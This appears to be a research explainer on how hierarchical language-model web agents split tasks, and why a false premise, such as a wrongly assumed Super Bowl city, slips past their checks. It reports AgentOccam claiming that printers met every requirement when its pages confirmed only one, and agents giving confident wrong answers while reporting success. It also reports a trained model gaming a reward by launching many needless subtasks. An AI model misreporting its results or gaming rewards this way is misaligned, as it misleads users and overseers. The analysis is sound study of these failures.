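| 1.2 X, F | Neither recipe has succeeded, but the agent hasn't tried B, so the code reopens the node | 1.2 E, 1.3 E, 1 X |
| 1.2 E | The code picks recipe B | 1.2.2 E, 1.2 X, 1.3 E, 1 X |
| 1.2.2 E, X, F | The click on recipe B fails too, and the code prunes the node | 1.2 X, 1.3 E, 1 X |
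| 1.2 X, F | The model suggests no other recipe, so the code prunes 1.2 and deletes 1.3 | 1 X |
| 1 X, F | The model finds the task incomplete and adds three children: close the pop-up (1.4), open recipe C (1.5), note the recipe (1.6) | 1 E |
| 1 E | The code pushes the new children | 1.4 E, 1.5 E, 1.6 E, 1 X |
| 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6, each E, X | All three actions succeed | 1 X |
| 1 X | The model confirms that the task is complete | empty |

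The agent recovers without repeating the search, because node 1.1 is still marked as successful. But the repair isn't especially efficient, because the model had to rewrite the original note, 1.3, as 1.6 even though nothing was wrong with it. A better repair of node 1.2 would have dealt with the pop-up one level lower and avoided both the deletion and the rewriting.

The recovery also depends on the kind of obstacle. The pop-up triggered it by making the clicks fail. If the click on recipe A had instead opened a subscription form, no node would have failed, just as none did for the recipe that contained butter, and the agent would have taken notes on the form. The completion check at the root might still detect that the notes contain no recipe, since the task requires one.

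### Which errors the tests can find

The code reliably detects a step that the browser can't carry out. The root check can also detect a missing subgoal, but less reliably, because the model has to infer what the task requires. The same backbone model wrote the plan, so if it left out a step then, it may well fail to detect the omission later.

Explicit constraints are easier to check because the model has a list to work from. One of the shopping tasks was to find three wireless printers under $150 that support both AirPrint and borderless 4×6 photos. StructuredAgent listed three printers but stated that none fully met the requirements. AgentOccam presented three printers as meeting all of them, although the pages it had seen confirmed this for only one. Both agents failed the task, but StructuredAgent's user would know to keep looking. This is one case, and the constraint-by-constraint summaries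 may have contributed as much to StructuredAgent's answer as the root check did.

The tests aren't designed to check premises. Lobo and colleagues instruct the model to enforce only the constraints that the user stated. This is a sensible rule, because Rosset and colleagues found that models often invent requirements when they write criteria for a task, and then mark down agents that did what the user wanted. But the rule also makes the model less likely to check whether the plan relies on an unverified assumption.

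The plan that searched for basket filters would therefore probably pass the root check too. If the user mentioned the coffee machine, the model should check whether the filter fits. But the agent never looked up the shape, so nothing in the notes contradicts the plan. A route to a wrongly assumed city also passes, because the map site returns a valid route to whatever city the agent enters.

A repair at the root could add a search for cone filters, but the code calls for a repair only after something has failed.

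## How do other agents represent subgoals and alternatives?

Other language-model agents divide their tasks differently from StructuredAgent. A node can stand for a subgoal, a separate agent or a web page, and success can be judged by program code, the model that did the work or a second model. They also differ in whether the plan includes a step for finding out a fact or is built as if the fact were already known.

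### Splitting a task only when it proves too hard

*ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) joined subgoals with explicit AND and OR operators well before StructuredAgent. A language model called the executor first attempts the whole task without a plan. It runs as a ReAct agent, the standard flat agent, which alternates between writing a thought and taking an action. If the executor reports failure, a planner splits the task into subtasks, typically three to five, and joins them with AND or OR. The program then handles each subtask the same way, down to a fixed depth.

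In a simulated household, the executor may fail to "put a clean mug on the desk" because it can't find a mug. The planner then makes finding one a separate subtask, which the rest of the plan depends on. If that fails too, the planner splits it into finding a mug on the countertop OR finding one in the cabinet. Prasad and colleagues kept their plans short partly because, they warn, incorrect assumptions can cause one error after another if the agent writes a ten-step plan before it knows where the mug is.

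With GPT-3.5, ADaPT completed about 72% of 134 household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, compared with 43% for ReAct. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, ADaPT completed 44% of 100 tasks and ReAct completed 32%. An agent that wrote a fixed plan at the start completed 17% of the WebShop tasks, fewer than ReAct, which writes no plan in advance.

ADaPT's weak point is that it splits a task only after the executor reports failure, and the executor judges its own success. In these text environments, its reports closely matched the true outcomes. But an executor that bought basket filters for a machine that takes cone filters would probably report "task completed", so the planner would never run.

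### One agent for each subgoal

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ReAcTree*, put a whole agent at each node. An agent node is a ReAct agent with a single subgoal and one extra option. Besides thinking and acting, it can expand, which means choosing a type of control flow and writing a list of smaller subgoals. Each of these goes to a new agent node. A control-flow node between the parent and its children decides how they run and combines their results. The idea comes from behaviour trees, which programmers use to control robots and game characters. ReAcTree has three types of control-flow node:

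- A sequence node runs its children in order and fails as soon as one of them fails, like an ordered AND node.
- A fallback node runs its children in order until one succeeds, like an OR node.
- A parallel node runs all its children (one after another, despite the name) and reports success if most of them succeeded.

StructuredAgent has no equivalent of the parallel node, which would have suited the search for purses in three colours. But the parallel node needs only a majority of its subgoals to succeed, while AND needs all of them. If the agent has an independent 80% chance of finding each purse, it finds all three only 51% of the time, but the parallel node reports success 90% of the time.

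An agent node that does its own work succeeds when the model marks the work as done, and no second model checks this. The node fails if the model gives up or reaches its decision limit.

Choi and colleagues illustrate the design with a request to bring a pudding and a juice to the coffee table. The agent node for "find and pick up pudding" first queries the working memory, a shared record of where the agents have seen each object, and finds no entry for pudding. The model picks the kitchen and the living room as the most likely places and expands the node into a fallback between them. The agent searches the kitchen and, when that fails, the living room.

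This is a good way to handle an unknown fact. The plan leaves the location open, and the agent tries one guess after another, storing what it sees in memory. This works because the agent can't pick up a pudding that isn't there, so a wrong guess fails visibly, unlike a wrong guess about the shape of a coffee filter.

Each agent node also works with very little context. At step $t$, the model at node $n$ chooses its next action from

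$$a_t^n \sim p_{\text{LLM}}(\cdot \mid P^n, g^n, c_t^n)$$

where $P^n$ holds general instructions and worked examples, $g^n$ is the node's subgoal, and $c_t^n$ is what this node has observed and done so far. The user's original request isn't among these inputs. Choi and colleagues argue that this isolation stops reasoning errors from spreading, and it should indeed keep a confused search for the pudding from affecting the search for the juice. But an agent node with a wrong subgoal has nothing to compare it with. StructuredAgent's model at least sees the user's task at every expansion.

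The main experiment used the 100 test tasks in WAH-NL, which take place in a simulated home with several rooms where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. With Qwen 2.5 72B and the working memory, ReAcTree completed 61% of the tasks and ReAct 31%. Without the working memory, they completed 48% and 26%, so it accounts for only part of ReAcTree's lead. Both agents also retrieved examples from earlier successful runs. With neither the working memory nor these examples, the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B completed 2% of the tasks with ReAcTree and 7% with ReAct.

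Choi and colleagues then repeated the experiment with fewer types of control flow. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Control flow allowed | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | LLaMA 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence only | 18 | 15 | 36 | 46 |
| Sequence and fallback | 28 | 38 | 58 | 61 |
| All three | 30 | 37 | 58 | 61 |

Fallback nodes added between 10 and 23 percentage points, while parallel nodes added almost nothing. This is direct evidence that alternatives help, although these tasks suit fallback nodes particularly well because much of the difficulty is in finding things. ReAcTree was also slower than ReAct, averaging 199 seconds compared with 109 on 19 tasks that both agents solved with LLaMA 3.1 70B.

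Of 39 failures with the 72B model, Choi and colleagues trace 13 to poor searching, 12 to execution, and only four to a missing or wrong subgoal. The remaining ten came from vague instructions, such as a request for two drinks. Some of these arguably belong with the four, because a guess about which drinks the user wants is also a premise. ReAcTree cannot revise a subgoal it has expanded wrongly.

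### Searching over single actions

Other agents look for alternatives among actions instead of subgoals. In the tree search of Koh and colleagues (2024), the agent explores several action paths from a page instead of committing to one. *Branch-and-Browse* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2025) builds on this search, with visited pages as nodes and actions such as clicks as edges. A model gives each page a score between 0 and 1, and the agent continues from the page with the highest score. The model doesn't need to write an OR node, because every candidate action is an alternative.

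To return to an earlier state, Branch-and-Browse loads the nearest saved URL and repeats only the actions that came after it. This can restore a half-completed form, which loading the URL alone would lose.

The agent built by He and colleagues also works from a list of subtasks. The model writes the list before it has seen any page, so the list may include a subtask such as finding a sales report on a home page that doesn't have one. After each round of exploration, the model can therefore rewrite the current subtask to fit what it has found, and can even replace an unreachable objective with a related one. StructuredAgent's expansion prompt, by contrast, forbids changing an objective. Changing the objective helps when a subtask rests on a wrong assumption about the site, but the new objective may no longer be what the user needs.

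On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a map, Branch-and-Browse completed 35.8% of tasks and the earlier tree search 19.2%, both with GPT-4o. With branching turned off, Branch-and-Browse completed 23.9% under the same overall budget, so branching added about 12 percentage points. But the scores it assigns during search measure progress on the current subtask, so they don't protect against a wrong subtask.

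Kumar, Khatri and Karande (2026), in *Think Hierarchically, Act Optimally*, a workshop paper at the planning conference ICAPS, combine the two approaches. ReAcTree writes the subgoals, and Monte Carlo tree search chooses the actions within each one. The search tries out actions in simulation, picking at each state $s$ the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c \cdot p_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

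Here $Q$ is the estimated value of the action, $N$ is the number of times the search has visited a state or tried an action there, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. The second term is larger for actions that have a high probability under the language model but that the search has rarely tried.

Subgoals make such a search much smaller. With three possible actions at each step, a 12-step task has $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ possible action sequences. Splitting the task into three subgoals of four steps each leaves only $3 \times 3^4 = 243$ sequences to search.

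On 100 ALFWorld tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, ReAct completed 19%, ReAcTree 24%, Monte Carlo search without subgoals 28%, and the combination of subgoals and search 65%. But the search can use simulator rewards to rate its trial runs, and a shopping site provides neither rewards nor trial purchases. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the method still depends on good subgoals.

### Does the agent follow its own plan?

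The systems above all use program code to control the order of work, whereas *AgentOccam* (2024) leaves that to the model. At each step, its prompt lets the model either refine the plan or act on the page. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark of tedious web tasks, describes the two main planning operations as branching, which generates alternative plans, and pruning, which drops a plan after poor intermediate results.

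This approach is more flexible than StructuredAgent. If the model reads that the coffee machine takes cone filters, it can immediately drop the plan to buy basket filters, even if the search for them has already succeeded. But an alternative exists only if the model writes one, and no code makes the agent return to it.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it matters whether code carries out an agent's plan. In one condition, a model wrote a plan and an ordinary ReAct agent received it in its prompt. In another, code carried out the plan, with a different program for each type of plan. A rule-based checker tested whether the ReAct agent's actions included every planned step in order, allowing extra actions in between.

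Depending on the model, the ReAct agent kept to its plan in 12% to 45% of runs on ALFWorld, the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and the browsing benchmark Mind2Web. On WebArena, it did so in 42% to 68%. It was least likely to keep to long plans. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 73% of its shortest plans but only 6% of those with more than ten steps. It also kept to 57% of its step-by-step plans there but only 15% of its hierarchical ones, probably in part because the hierarchical plans had more than twice as many steps.

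These percentages are rough, because two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and the checker's agreement with them was about as weak. Leaving out a step also isn't always a mistake, since some planned steps turn out to be unnecessary.

The success rates show more clearly what enforcement is worth. These are the percentages of tasks that DeepSeek-V4 completed:

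| Benchmark | ReAct, no plan | ReAct with a plan in its prompt | Code runs a hierarchical plan | Code tries several plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0 | 48.0 | 84.0 | 91.8 |
| WebArena | 45.5 | 47.2 | 53.7 | 58.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4 | 36.0 | 44.2 | 40.0 |
| Mind2Web | 5.8 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

Putting a plan in the prompt made little difference and slightly lowered the score on two benchmarks. Running a hierarchical plan in code helped greatly in the household game, modestly on WebArena and SWE-bench Verified, and hardly at all on Mind2Web. The last column comes from a program that runs up to four plans, each from a fresh start, and keeps the result that a judge prefers. Extra attempts alone don't explain its lead on WebArena, because three ReAct attempts with the same judge reached only 45.2%. But a fresh start is often impossible on a live site, so the hierarchical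 column is the better guide for a browser agent.

Oota and colleagues also had a model rate the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 before execution. The ratings barely predicted success, with correlations of at most 0.18. Most types of plan averaged above 2.4, which left little variation in the ratings to correlate with success. Still, the result suggests that reading a plan is a poor way to tell whether it will work.

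Enforcing a plan is a disadvantage when the plan is wrong. Code that runs every step will buy the basket filters, whereas an agent that drifts from its plan may happen to notice the cone filters and buy those instead.

### Training a model to delegate

Most of these agents put a planning program around a model that wasn't trained to use it. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty et al., 2026) instead trains a model to split up tasks. The model writes Python code and can call a function that launches a copy of itself on a subtask and returns the copy's answer. The copy can launch further copies. There are no AND or OR nodes, but the model can write an "if" statement for a fallback, or launch several copies at once when their subtasks don't depend on each other.

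During training, each copy receives a reward for its own task $X$ and, in some experiments, a bonus for delegating well:

$$R(X) = s(X) + \frac{\lambda}{|C(X)|} \sum_{c \in C(X)} s(c)$$

where $s$ is a success score from 0 to 1, $C(X)$ is the set of subtasks that the copy handed out, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a copy that succeeds and has three of its four subtasks succeed gets $1 + 0.4 \times 0.75 = 1.3$. When Gandhi and colleagues rewarded the number of successful subtasks instead of the average, the model learned to launch many easy, unnecessary ones, and its success rate collapsed.

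The researchers tested the method on DeepDive, a set of research questions that require several web searches. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the recursive agent answered 40% of 50 held-out questions, compared with 24% for a single agent they had also trained. The recursive agent took about 18 times as long on the questions that both answered.

DeepDive comes closest to giving every premise its own subgoal. One question describes a Southeast Asian state, its last ruler and a legend about him without naming any of them, and asks when a film of the legend came out. The agent has to identify the ruler to find the legend, and the legend to find the film. Only 1.6% of the delegated subtasks in DeepDive ran in parallel, because most needed the answer to an earlier subtask.

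A wrong answer early in such a chain therefore does a lot of harm, and the reward may do little to discourage it. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, scores each copy on the subtask it received. If the agent picks the wrong ruler, a copy that correctly finds a legend about that ruler can still earn full credit, although the top-level copy loses its reward for the final answer.

### The designs side by side

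None of these systems has a rule that creates a node for a fact the model treats as already known. ADaPT and ReAcTree plan a search for a missing object because the task can't continue without that object, and DeepDive questions leave out the names, so the agent has to look things up.

| Design | What a node is | How it expresses alternatives | Who judges a subgoal | Does a needed fact get its own subgoal? |
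|---|---|---|---|---|
| StructuredAgent | A subgoal or a browser action | OR nodes | Mostly code, with a model check at the root | Only if the model plans a lookup |
| ADaPT | A subtask | OR operator, after a failure | The model that did the work | Often for an object's location |
| ReAcTree | An agent with one subgoal | Fallback nodes | The model that did the work; code combines the results | Often for an object's location |
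| ReAcTree with Monte Carlo search | A subgoal, with a search over actions inside it | Fallback nodes and simulated actions | As in ReAcTree, with rewards to guide the search | As in ReAcTree |
| AgentOccam | A plan that the model edits | Branching by the model | The model that did the work | Only if the model plans a lookup |
| Branch-and-Browse | A visited page | Several actions from each page | A model that scores pages | No, but the model can rewrite a subtask |
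| Recursive Agent Optimization | A copy of the model with one task | Ordinary program code | The copy that delegated it; a verifier or judge model in training | When the model delegates the question |

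## How can one wrongly assumed destination ruin a whole task unnoticed?

Lobo and colleagues published a case in which a user asked StructuredAgent for a driving route between the home cities of two championship-winning American football teams. The agent's backbone model wrote both cities into the plan as known facts without looking up either team, and the agent reported a real route to the wrong city.

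### Four subgoals and no lookup

The user asked for the path and travel time from the home of the 1980 Super Bowl champions to the home of the 1991 champions. The Super Bowl is the game that decides the championship of the National Football League. For the route, the agent used OpenStreetMap, a free online map with a directions feature. The first level of its plan had four subgoals:

1. click the directions feature
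2. enter "Pittsburgh, PA" in the "From" field
3. enter "Washington, DC" in the "To" field
4. note the route and the travel time.

None of these has anything to do with football. The user's request contains two unknown cities, so a plan that took nothing for granted would be

$$\text{task} = \text{find the 1980 city} \wedge \text{find the 1991 city} \wedge \text{get the route}$$

The model planned only the last part and filled in the cities itself.

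The agent answered that the drive is 391 km long and takes 4 hours 57 minutes. Lobo and colleagues give the correct answer as 599 km and 7 hours 23 minutes, from Pittsburgh to East Rutherford, New Jersey, where the New York Giants play. A user who trusted the agent would underestimate the drive by about two and a half hours and arrive in the wrong city.

The answer is convincing because most of it is probably true. It lists the roads in order, from I-376 out of Pittsburgh to Pennsylvania Avenue in Washington, and the distance and time come from the map. A user who checked the route on another map would find similar figures. The mistake is in a few words that call Washington the home of the 1991 champions.

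The agent could almost certainly have looked the teams up. Lobo and colleagues don't name the benchmark the task comes from, but it is probably WebArena. In a corrected version of the run, the agent leaves OpenStreetMap for a homepage with a link to Wikipedia, and WebArena includes copies of both sites. Zhou, Xu and colleagues explain in *WebArena* that they added Wikipedia and other reference works because people often need to look things up during a task. One of their example tasks is to plan a short driving tour of Pittsburgh's art museums and save the order in a code repository. The agent is supposed to search Wikipedia for the museums before finding them on the map, and the Super Bowl task calls for the same sequence.

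Still, it's easy to see why a model would plan to use only the map site. Only 5.9% of WebArena's 812 tasks, or about 48, need more than one site. Most of its map tasks name their places, such as a walk from Carnegie Mellon University to a nearby Starbucks, and the four-step plan is right for those. A few others don't name the destination, much like the Super Bowl task. One asks for the driving distance from Carnegie Mellon to the top computer science school in Massachusetts, so the agent has to decide which school that is before it can fill in the "To" field.

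### Two ways to read the years

Washington is an understandable mistake, because "the 1991 champions" can mean either the team that won the game played in 1991 or the team that won the 1991 season, whose final game was played in 1992. According to Wikipedia's *List of Super Bowl champions*, the game ends a season that began in the previous calendar year. WTOP's *Super Bowl Champions*, a list on the website of a Washington news station, dates each result by the year the game was played. Dating the results by season instead moves each one back a year.

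| Reading | 1980 champions | 1991 champions |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the game | Pittsburgh (beat the Los Angeles Rams 31–19) | New York Giants (beat Buffalo 20–19) |
| Year of the season | Oakland (beat Philadelphia 27–10 in 1981) | Washington (beat Buffalo 37–24 in 1992) |
| The agent's plan | Pittsburgh | Washington |

The agent's pair fits neither reading. It took Pittsburgh from the first and Washington from the second.

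Lobo and colleagues don't discuss this ambiguity, and the answer they give as correct uses the year of the game. But people also commonly name teams by season. *Counting down the 25 best Eagles to ever play* (Simpson, 2025), a Philadelphia Inquirer ranking, limits its list to players from the team's 1980, 2004, 2017 and 2022 squads, which by WTOP's dates played their Super Bowls in 1981, 2005, 2018 and 2023. A football fan could well mean Oakland and Washington. The right answer would then be a drive across the continent, and the published correction would also be wrong.

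The question is ambiguous about the years, but the agent's answer is wrong under either reading, which makes the case more informative. If the agent had answered with Oakland and Washington, one could say that it had merely understood the question differently.

The error may have come from the way text about football links cities to years, although nothing in the published case confirms this. Such text connects Washington with 1991, the season for which it won the title, and Pittsburgh with 1980, the year in which its winning game was played. The model wrote each city straight into its own subgoal, so it never had to decide whether both years meant the season or the date of the game. An agent that read both winners from a single list would probably have produced a consistent pair, though not necessarily the pair the user wanted.

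"Home" is ambiguous as well. The Giants are named for New York but play in New Jersey. The Raiders were based in Oakland when they won the 1981 game but now play in Las Vegas, so the home of the 1980 season's champions depends on whether the user means their home then or now. Each city in the plan therefore depends on assumptions about what the year refers to, which team won, and which place counts as that team's home, but the plan shows only the city's name.

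Lobo and colleagues don't say which destination an automatic evaluator would accept for this task. Their WebArena experiments used the benchmark's own evaluators, which check page content and web addresses in code. An evaluator of this kind would have to be written with the right destination already fixed. If it looked for "New York" in the "To" field, it would reject East Rutherford, and if it followed the year of the game, it would reject Oakland to Washington. A failing score alone wouldn't show whether the agent had misremembered a champion or chosen a different but reasonable reading of the task.

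Ambiguity was a known weakness of WebArena. *WebArena Verified* audited all 812 tasks, clarifying ambiguous instructions and repairing faulty evaluations. *WebArena-Verified*, the software company ServiceNow's guide to the revised benchmark, adds that reviewers checked every task, reference answer and evaluator by hand. In this case, a few extra words, such as "the team that won the Super Bowl played in January 1991", would have removed the ambiguity, but the agent would still have had to find out who won.

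### How the wrong city passes every check

The published case shows the plan and the final answer but not the steps between them. The steps below are inferred from StructuredAgent's prompts and pseudocode, so the actual run may have differed. They assume that the root is an AND node and that each of the four subgoals is an action node, as the subgoals' wording suggests.

The problem starts when the model expands the root. Besides the rule against redundant subgoals, Lobo and colleagues instruct the model to "structure plans as a knowledgeable efficient human would". A knowledgeable human who remembers the 1991 champions doesn't look them up. This is good advice when the memory is right, but the model has no separate step for assessing how sure it is. Lobo and colleagues also tell the model not to consider subgoals that the agent can't carry out on the web page. The agent can leave the map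 for another site, so this rule doesn't forbid a lookup, but it does draw the model's attention to the current page, which has a directions button and no information about football.

When the code reaches the third subgoal, the model has to turn "enter Washington, DC in the To field" into a browser command. The user's task never mentions Washington, but the model can't enter a different city without breaking the rule against changing a subgoal's objective.

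The browser then types the text, the map returns a route, and the code marks the subgoal as a success.

The observation summarizer probably offers the best chance of catching the mistake. If the model strictly followed its instruction not to make assumptions, it would write after the third action that no page had confirmed the 1991 champions and recommend a lookup. The completion check at the root reads this recommendation, so it could reject the plan, and a repair could add the missing steps. StructuredAgent can therefore recover from this error, but only if the model flags as unconfirmed something it has just written as a plain instruction.

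The global tree update can also change the destination, but only until the third action completes the third subgoal. The update runs twice before then, once after the agent clicks the directions feature and again after it enters Pittsburgh. Each time, the model could reword the third subgoal to name a different city. But the browser shows only the map at both points, so the model would have to correct the city from memory.

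The completion check at the root covers stated constraints, including "the home of the 1991 Super Bowl champions". But to test that constraint, the model needs to know who the champions were, and its only source at this point is the same memory that produced "Washington". The notes and summaries would describe a successful search for a route between two cities.

This check most likely passed. The published answer alone doesn't prove it, since the model has to write an answer even when the task is incomplete. But in the printer task described earlier, the agent reported that its results fell short, and the Super Bowl answer has no such warning.

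The answer calls Washington the home of the "Redskins/Commanders", the team's former and current names, but none of the four subgoals mentions a team. The model is supposed to write the answer using only the notes and the planning tree. Either it had already put the team into the note, or it added the name from memory while writing the answer. In both cases, one sentence combines a fact the agent read on the map with one it never looked up, and the user can't tell which is which.

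Under the same assumptions, a run like this takes 13 model calls: five expansions, three summaries, three tree updates, the completion check and the final answer. The first call writes the plan. Ten of the other twelve include both the user's question and the words "Washington, DC". The exceptions are the first two summaries, which come before the agent has typed the destination. The model could catch the mistake in any of those ten calls, but none of the prompts includes a specific instruction to check where the city came from. The calls also use the same backbone model, so if it misremembers the champions in one call, it is likely to do so in the others.

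Lobo and colleagues acknowledge that the system depends on good decompositions and warn that poor ones "can cascade into subtree failures". The Super Bowl plan is a poor decomposition, but it doesn't appear to have caused any failure inside the tree. A failed subtree would have been better for the user, because the code would have triggered a repair.

### What a failed click would have set off

A wrong destination is a silent error, meaning one that triggers no failure signal, so the agent carries on as if nothing were wrong. Most of StructuredAgent's recovery machinery responds to errors that do trigger a signal. Suppose that the model had known the right cities but the directions button had disappeared from the page. The table compares that run with the published case, again based on the pseudocode.

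| | The directions button is missing | The destination is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Response from the browser | An error | A normal page with a route |
| Status of the action node | Failed, after several tries | Success |
| Effect on the plan | The code deletes the later subgoals and asks the model to repair the root | The agent moves on to the next subgoal |
| Result for the user | A later answer, or a report that the task failed | A wrong answer that looks complete |

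A missing button might have helped correct the wrong destination. If the first click had failed, the code would have deleted the three later subgoals, including the one that names Washington, and the model would have had to rewrite the rest of the plan. It would then have had another chance to choose the destination, though it would probably have chosen Washington again. In the published case, the first steps seem to have succeeded, so the model's first guess stayed in the plan.

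The usual records of a run wouldn't help much in finding the mistake either. WebArena-Verified logs the traffic between the browser and the website, with a status code for each response. ServiceNow also requires the agent to report its outcome, using codes such as "SUCCESS" or "NOT_FOUND_ERROR". A run with the wrong destination would presumably contain only normal responses, and the agent would report success because it would have no reason to report anything else. Someone reading the log would notice that the agent never opened a page about football only if they already knew that it should have.

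The run with the false premise looks better than a correct one if they are compared by number of steps, time taken or number of errors along the way. It needs only three browser operations and a note, while the corrected plan has to go to the homepage, open Wikipedia, find two champions and their home cities, and return to the map before it can start on the route.

A far-fetched false premise tends to be easier to notice than a plausible one. If the model had assumed that the champions came from Honolulu, the map would have found no road from Pittsburgh. The typing would still count as a success, but the page would show that something was wrong, and the summarizer would probably report it. Washington is a plausible guess, and plausible guesses tend to produce normal-looking pages. A model with more world knowledge will make fewer of these mistakes, but the rest may be harder to spot.

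### How much a shared premise can cost

One published case shows that such an error can happen, but not how often. Lobo and colleagues chose this case to illustrate how a person can correct a plan, and they don't report how many plans they looked through to find it or which backbone model they used for it. Most of their experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model, and a newer one might remember the champions correctly. The numbers in the rest of this section are therefore invented to show how a false premise combines with other errors, whatever the real rates are.

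Let $q$ be the probability that the premise is right, and suppose the plan has $n$ steps that each work with probability $a$, independently of each other and of the premise. The task succeeds only if the premise is right and every step works:

$$P(\text{success}) = q \, a^n$$

With $q = 0.8$, $a = 0.95$ and four steps, the probability of success is $0.8 \times 0.95^4$, or about 65%. Even if every step worked perfectly, the task would succeed only 80% of the time, because better clicking and typing can't correct a wrong destination.

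A task can depend on several premises that are each usually right but are all right only about 80% of the time. If two assumed cities are each right 90% of the time, independently of each other, both are right 81% of the time. If each city depends on three independent premises, as in the Super Bowl task, and each of the six premises is right 96% of the time, all six are right only 78% of the time.

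The next table shows how different improvements to the agent affect the results. "Finished but wrong" means every step worked but the premise was false, so the user gets a confident wrong answer. In the remaining runs, a step fails and the agent can report it.

| Version of the agent | Succeeds | Finished but wrong | Stops with a visible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65% | 16% | 19% |
| One retry for every failed step | 79% | 20% | 1% |
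| Perfect steps | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Original steps, premise right 90% of the time | 73% | 8% | 19% |

Retries raise the success rate by 14 percentage points and almost eliminate visible failures. But they also increase confident wrong answers from 16% of runs to 20%, because some runs that used to break down now reach the wrong destination. One in five finished runs is wrong with or without retries, so the answers a user sees are no more trustworthy than before.

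Improving the premise, shown in the last row, raises the success rate less than retries do, but it halves the share of confident wrong answers. Which improvement is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and it could be a lot worse for someone about to drive to another city.

OR nodes have the same limit as retries. Suppose the plan has two alternatives, and each works 70% of the time if the premise is right and never if it is false. At least one of them works with probability

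$$0.8 \times (1 - 0.3^2) \approx 0.73$$

Measured separately, each alternative succeeds $0.8 \times 0.7 = 56\%$ of the time. Someone who treated the two as independent would expect a combined success rate of $1 - 0.44^2$, or about 81%. This overestimate grows with the number of alternatives. Five independent alternatives would reach 98%, but five that share the premise can't exceed 80%.

This calculation is still generous to the OR node, because it assumes that the agent can tell when an alternative has failed. When it can, a failure is useful evidence. If the first alternative fails, the probability that the premise is right drops from 80% to

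$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2} \approx 55\%$$

At that point, checking the premise may be better than trying the second alternative. In the Super Bowl task, however, the first alternative would appear to work, so the agent would never try the second. Even an OR node with both Washington and East Rutherford as destinations wouldn't have solved the problem, because the map returns a route to either city and StructuredAgent accepts the first alternative that works.

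A check aimed at the premise itself is the only change that raises the ceiling. Suppose the check detects half of all false premises and the agent then corrects 90% of those it detects. The premise is now right with probability

$$0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.89$$

With the original four steps, a check that misses half of the errors would still raise the task's success rate from 65% to about 72%.

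The formula leaves out false alarms, where the check flags a city that was right. If the lookup then confirms the city, the agent usually loses only the time the lookup took. The check does harm when the lookup replaces a right answer with a wrong one. With these numbers, the check does more good than harm unless it makes more than about 11% of the right premises wrong. In the Super Bowl task, for example, a lookup would change Pittsburgh, which was correct, to Oakland if the user meant the year of the game and the agent found a page that lists champions by season.

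## How often is the plan at fault, and how often its execution?

Researchers disagree about whether agents are weaker at planning or at execution. In one study, browser agents failed almost two thirds of their tasks even when given correct subgoals. In another, upgrading the model that plans raised accuracy more than four times as much as upgrading the model that searches. The two studies used very different tasks, and researchers also define the boundary between planning and execution differently. It is harder to tell from these studies how often a plan rests on a false premise, like the wrong city in the Super Bowl task.

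### What happens when the plan is correct?

A direct way to measure execution is to give the agent a correct plan, so that any remaining failures come from execution.

Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, ran this experiment on the 104 test tasks of Mind2Web-Live, which run on live websites. Experts had already marked the points that a successful run must pass through. A language model turned these points into short plans, and the researchers corrected the plans by hand. An agent using GPT-5 nano then tried to carry out each plan one subgoal at a time.

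The agent completed every subgoal in 38.5% of the tasks and met the user's request in 36.4%. With human plans, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 29.2% of tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 17.3%. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that execution is the main bottleneck.

Many of the errors were elementary. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and when it tried to go straight to a web address, the page didn't exist 32% of the time. In one task, the agent should have filtered by "Safety department" but clicked a button labelled "Safety", which opened a page about the company's safety practices. In another, it was looking for deals at an amusement park and tried three times to select the park from a menu, getting the same error each time.

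Planning further ahead doesn't solve this problem. Shahnovsky and Dror compared an agent that writes its full plan in advance with one that works step by step, on tasks whose answers have several parts. The agent that planned in advance produced an answer in 48 tasks, and the step-by-step agent produced one in 55.

### How good were the models' own plans?

Aghzal and colleagues also had the models write plans in both plain language and PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a notation from classical planning in which every action has preconditions and effects. A PDDL plan for finding the cheapest red T-shirt has three steps: `(search "red t-shirt")`, `(filter_by_price "low")` and `(select_top_result)`. A separate file defines the actions and can state, for example, that logging in requires the login page to be open and leaves the user logged in.

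The next table compares GPT-5 nano's plans with the human ones.

| | Plain language | PDDL |
|---|---|---|
| Human steps that match a single model step | 60.6% | 67.7% |
| Human steps that the model split into several | 29.5% | 22.7% |
| Human steps that the model covered only in part | 5.7% | 7.4% |
| Human steps missing from the model's plan | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Model steps with no human counterpart | 29.4% | 15.4% |
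| Average number of subgoals (human plans: 3.0) | 5.5 | 4.4 |

The plans matched 60.6% of the human steps, and most of the remaining steps were there in smaller pieces. The plans were wordy more often than they were incomplete. The agent did only slightly worse with the PDDL plans than with the human ones, so the model's own planning did little harm on these tasks. This result is at least as important as the 36.4%. The agent did worse with the plain-language plans.

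PDDL probably helped by keeping the plans short. It didn't prove that the plans would work, because the model wrote the plan first and then the preconditions, with instructions to make the two consistent, and nothing ensured that the preconditions matched the real website.

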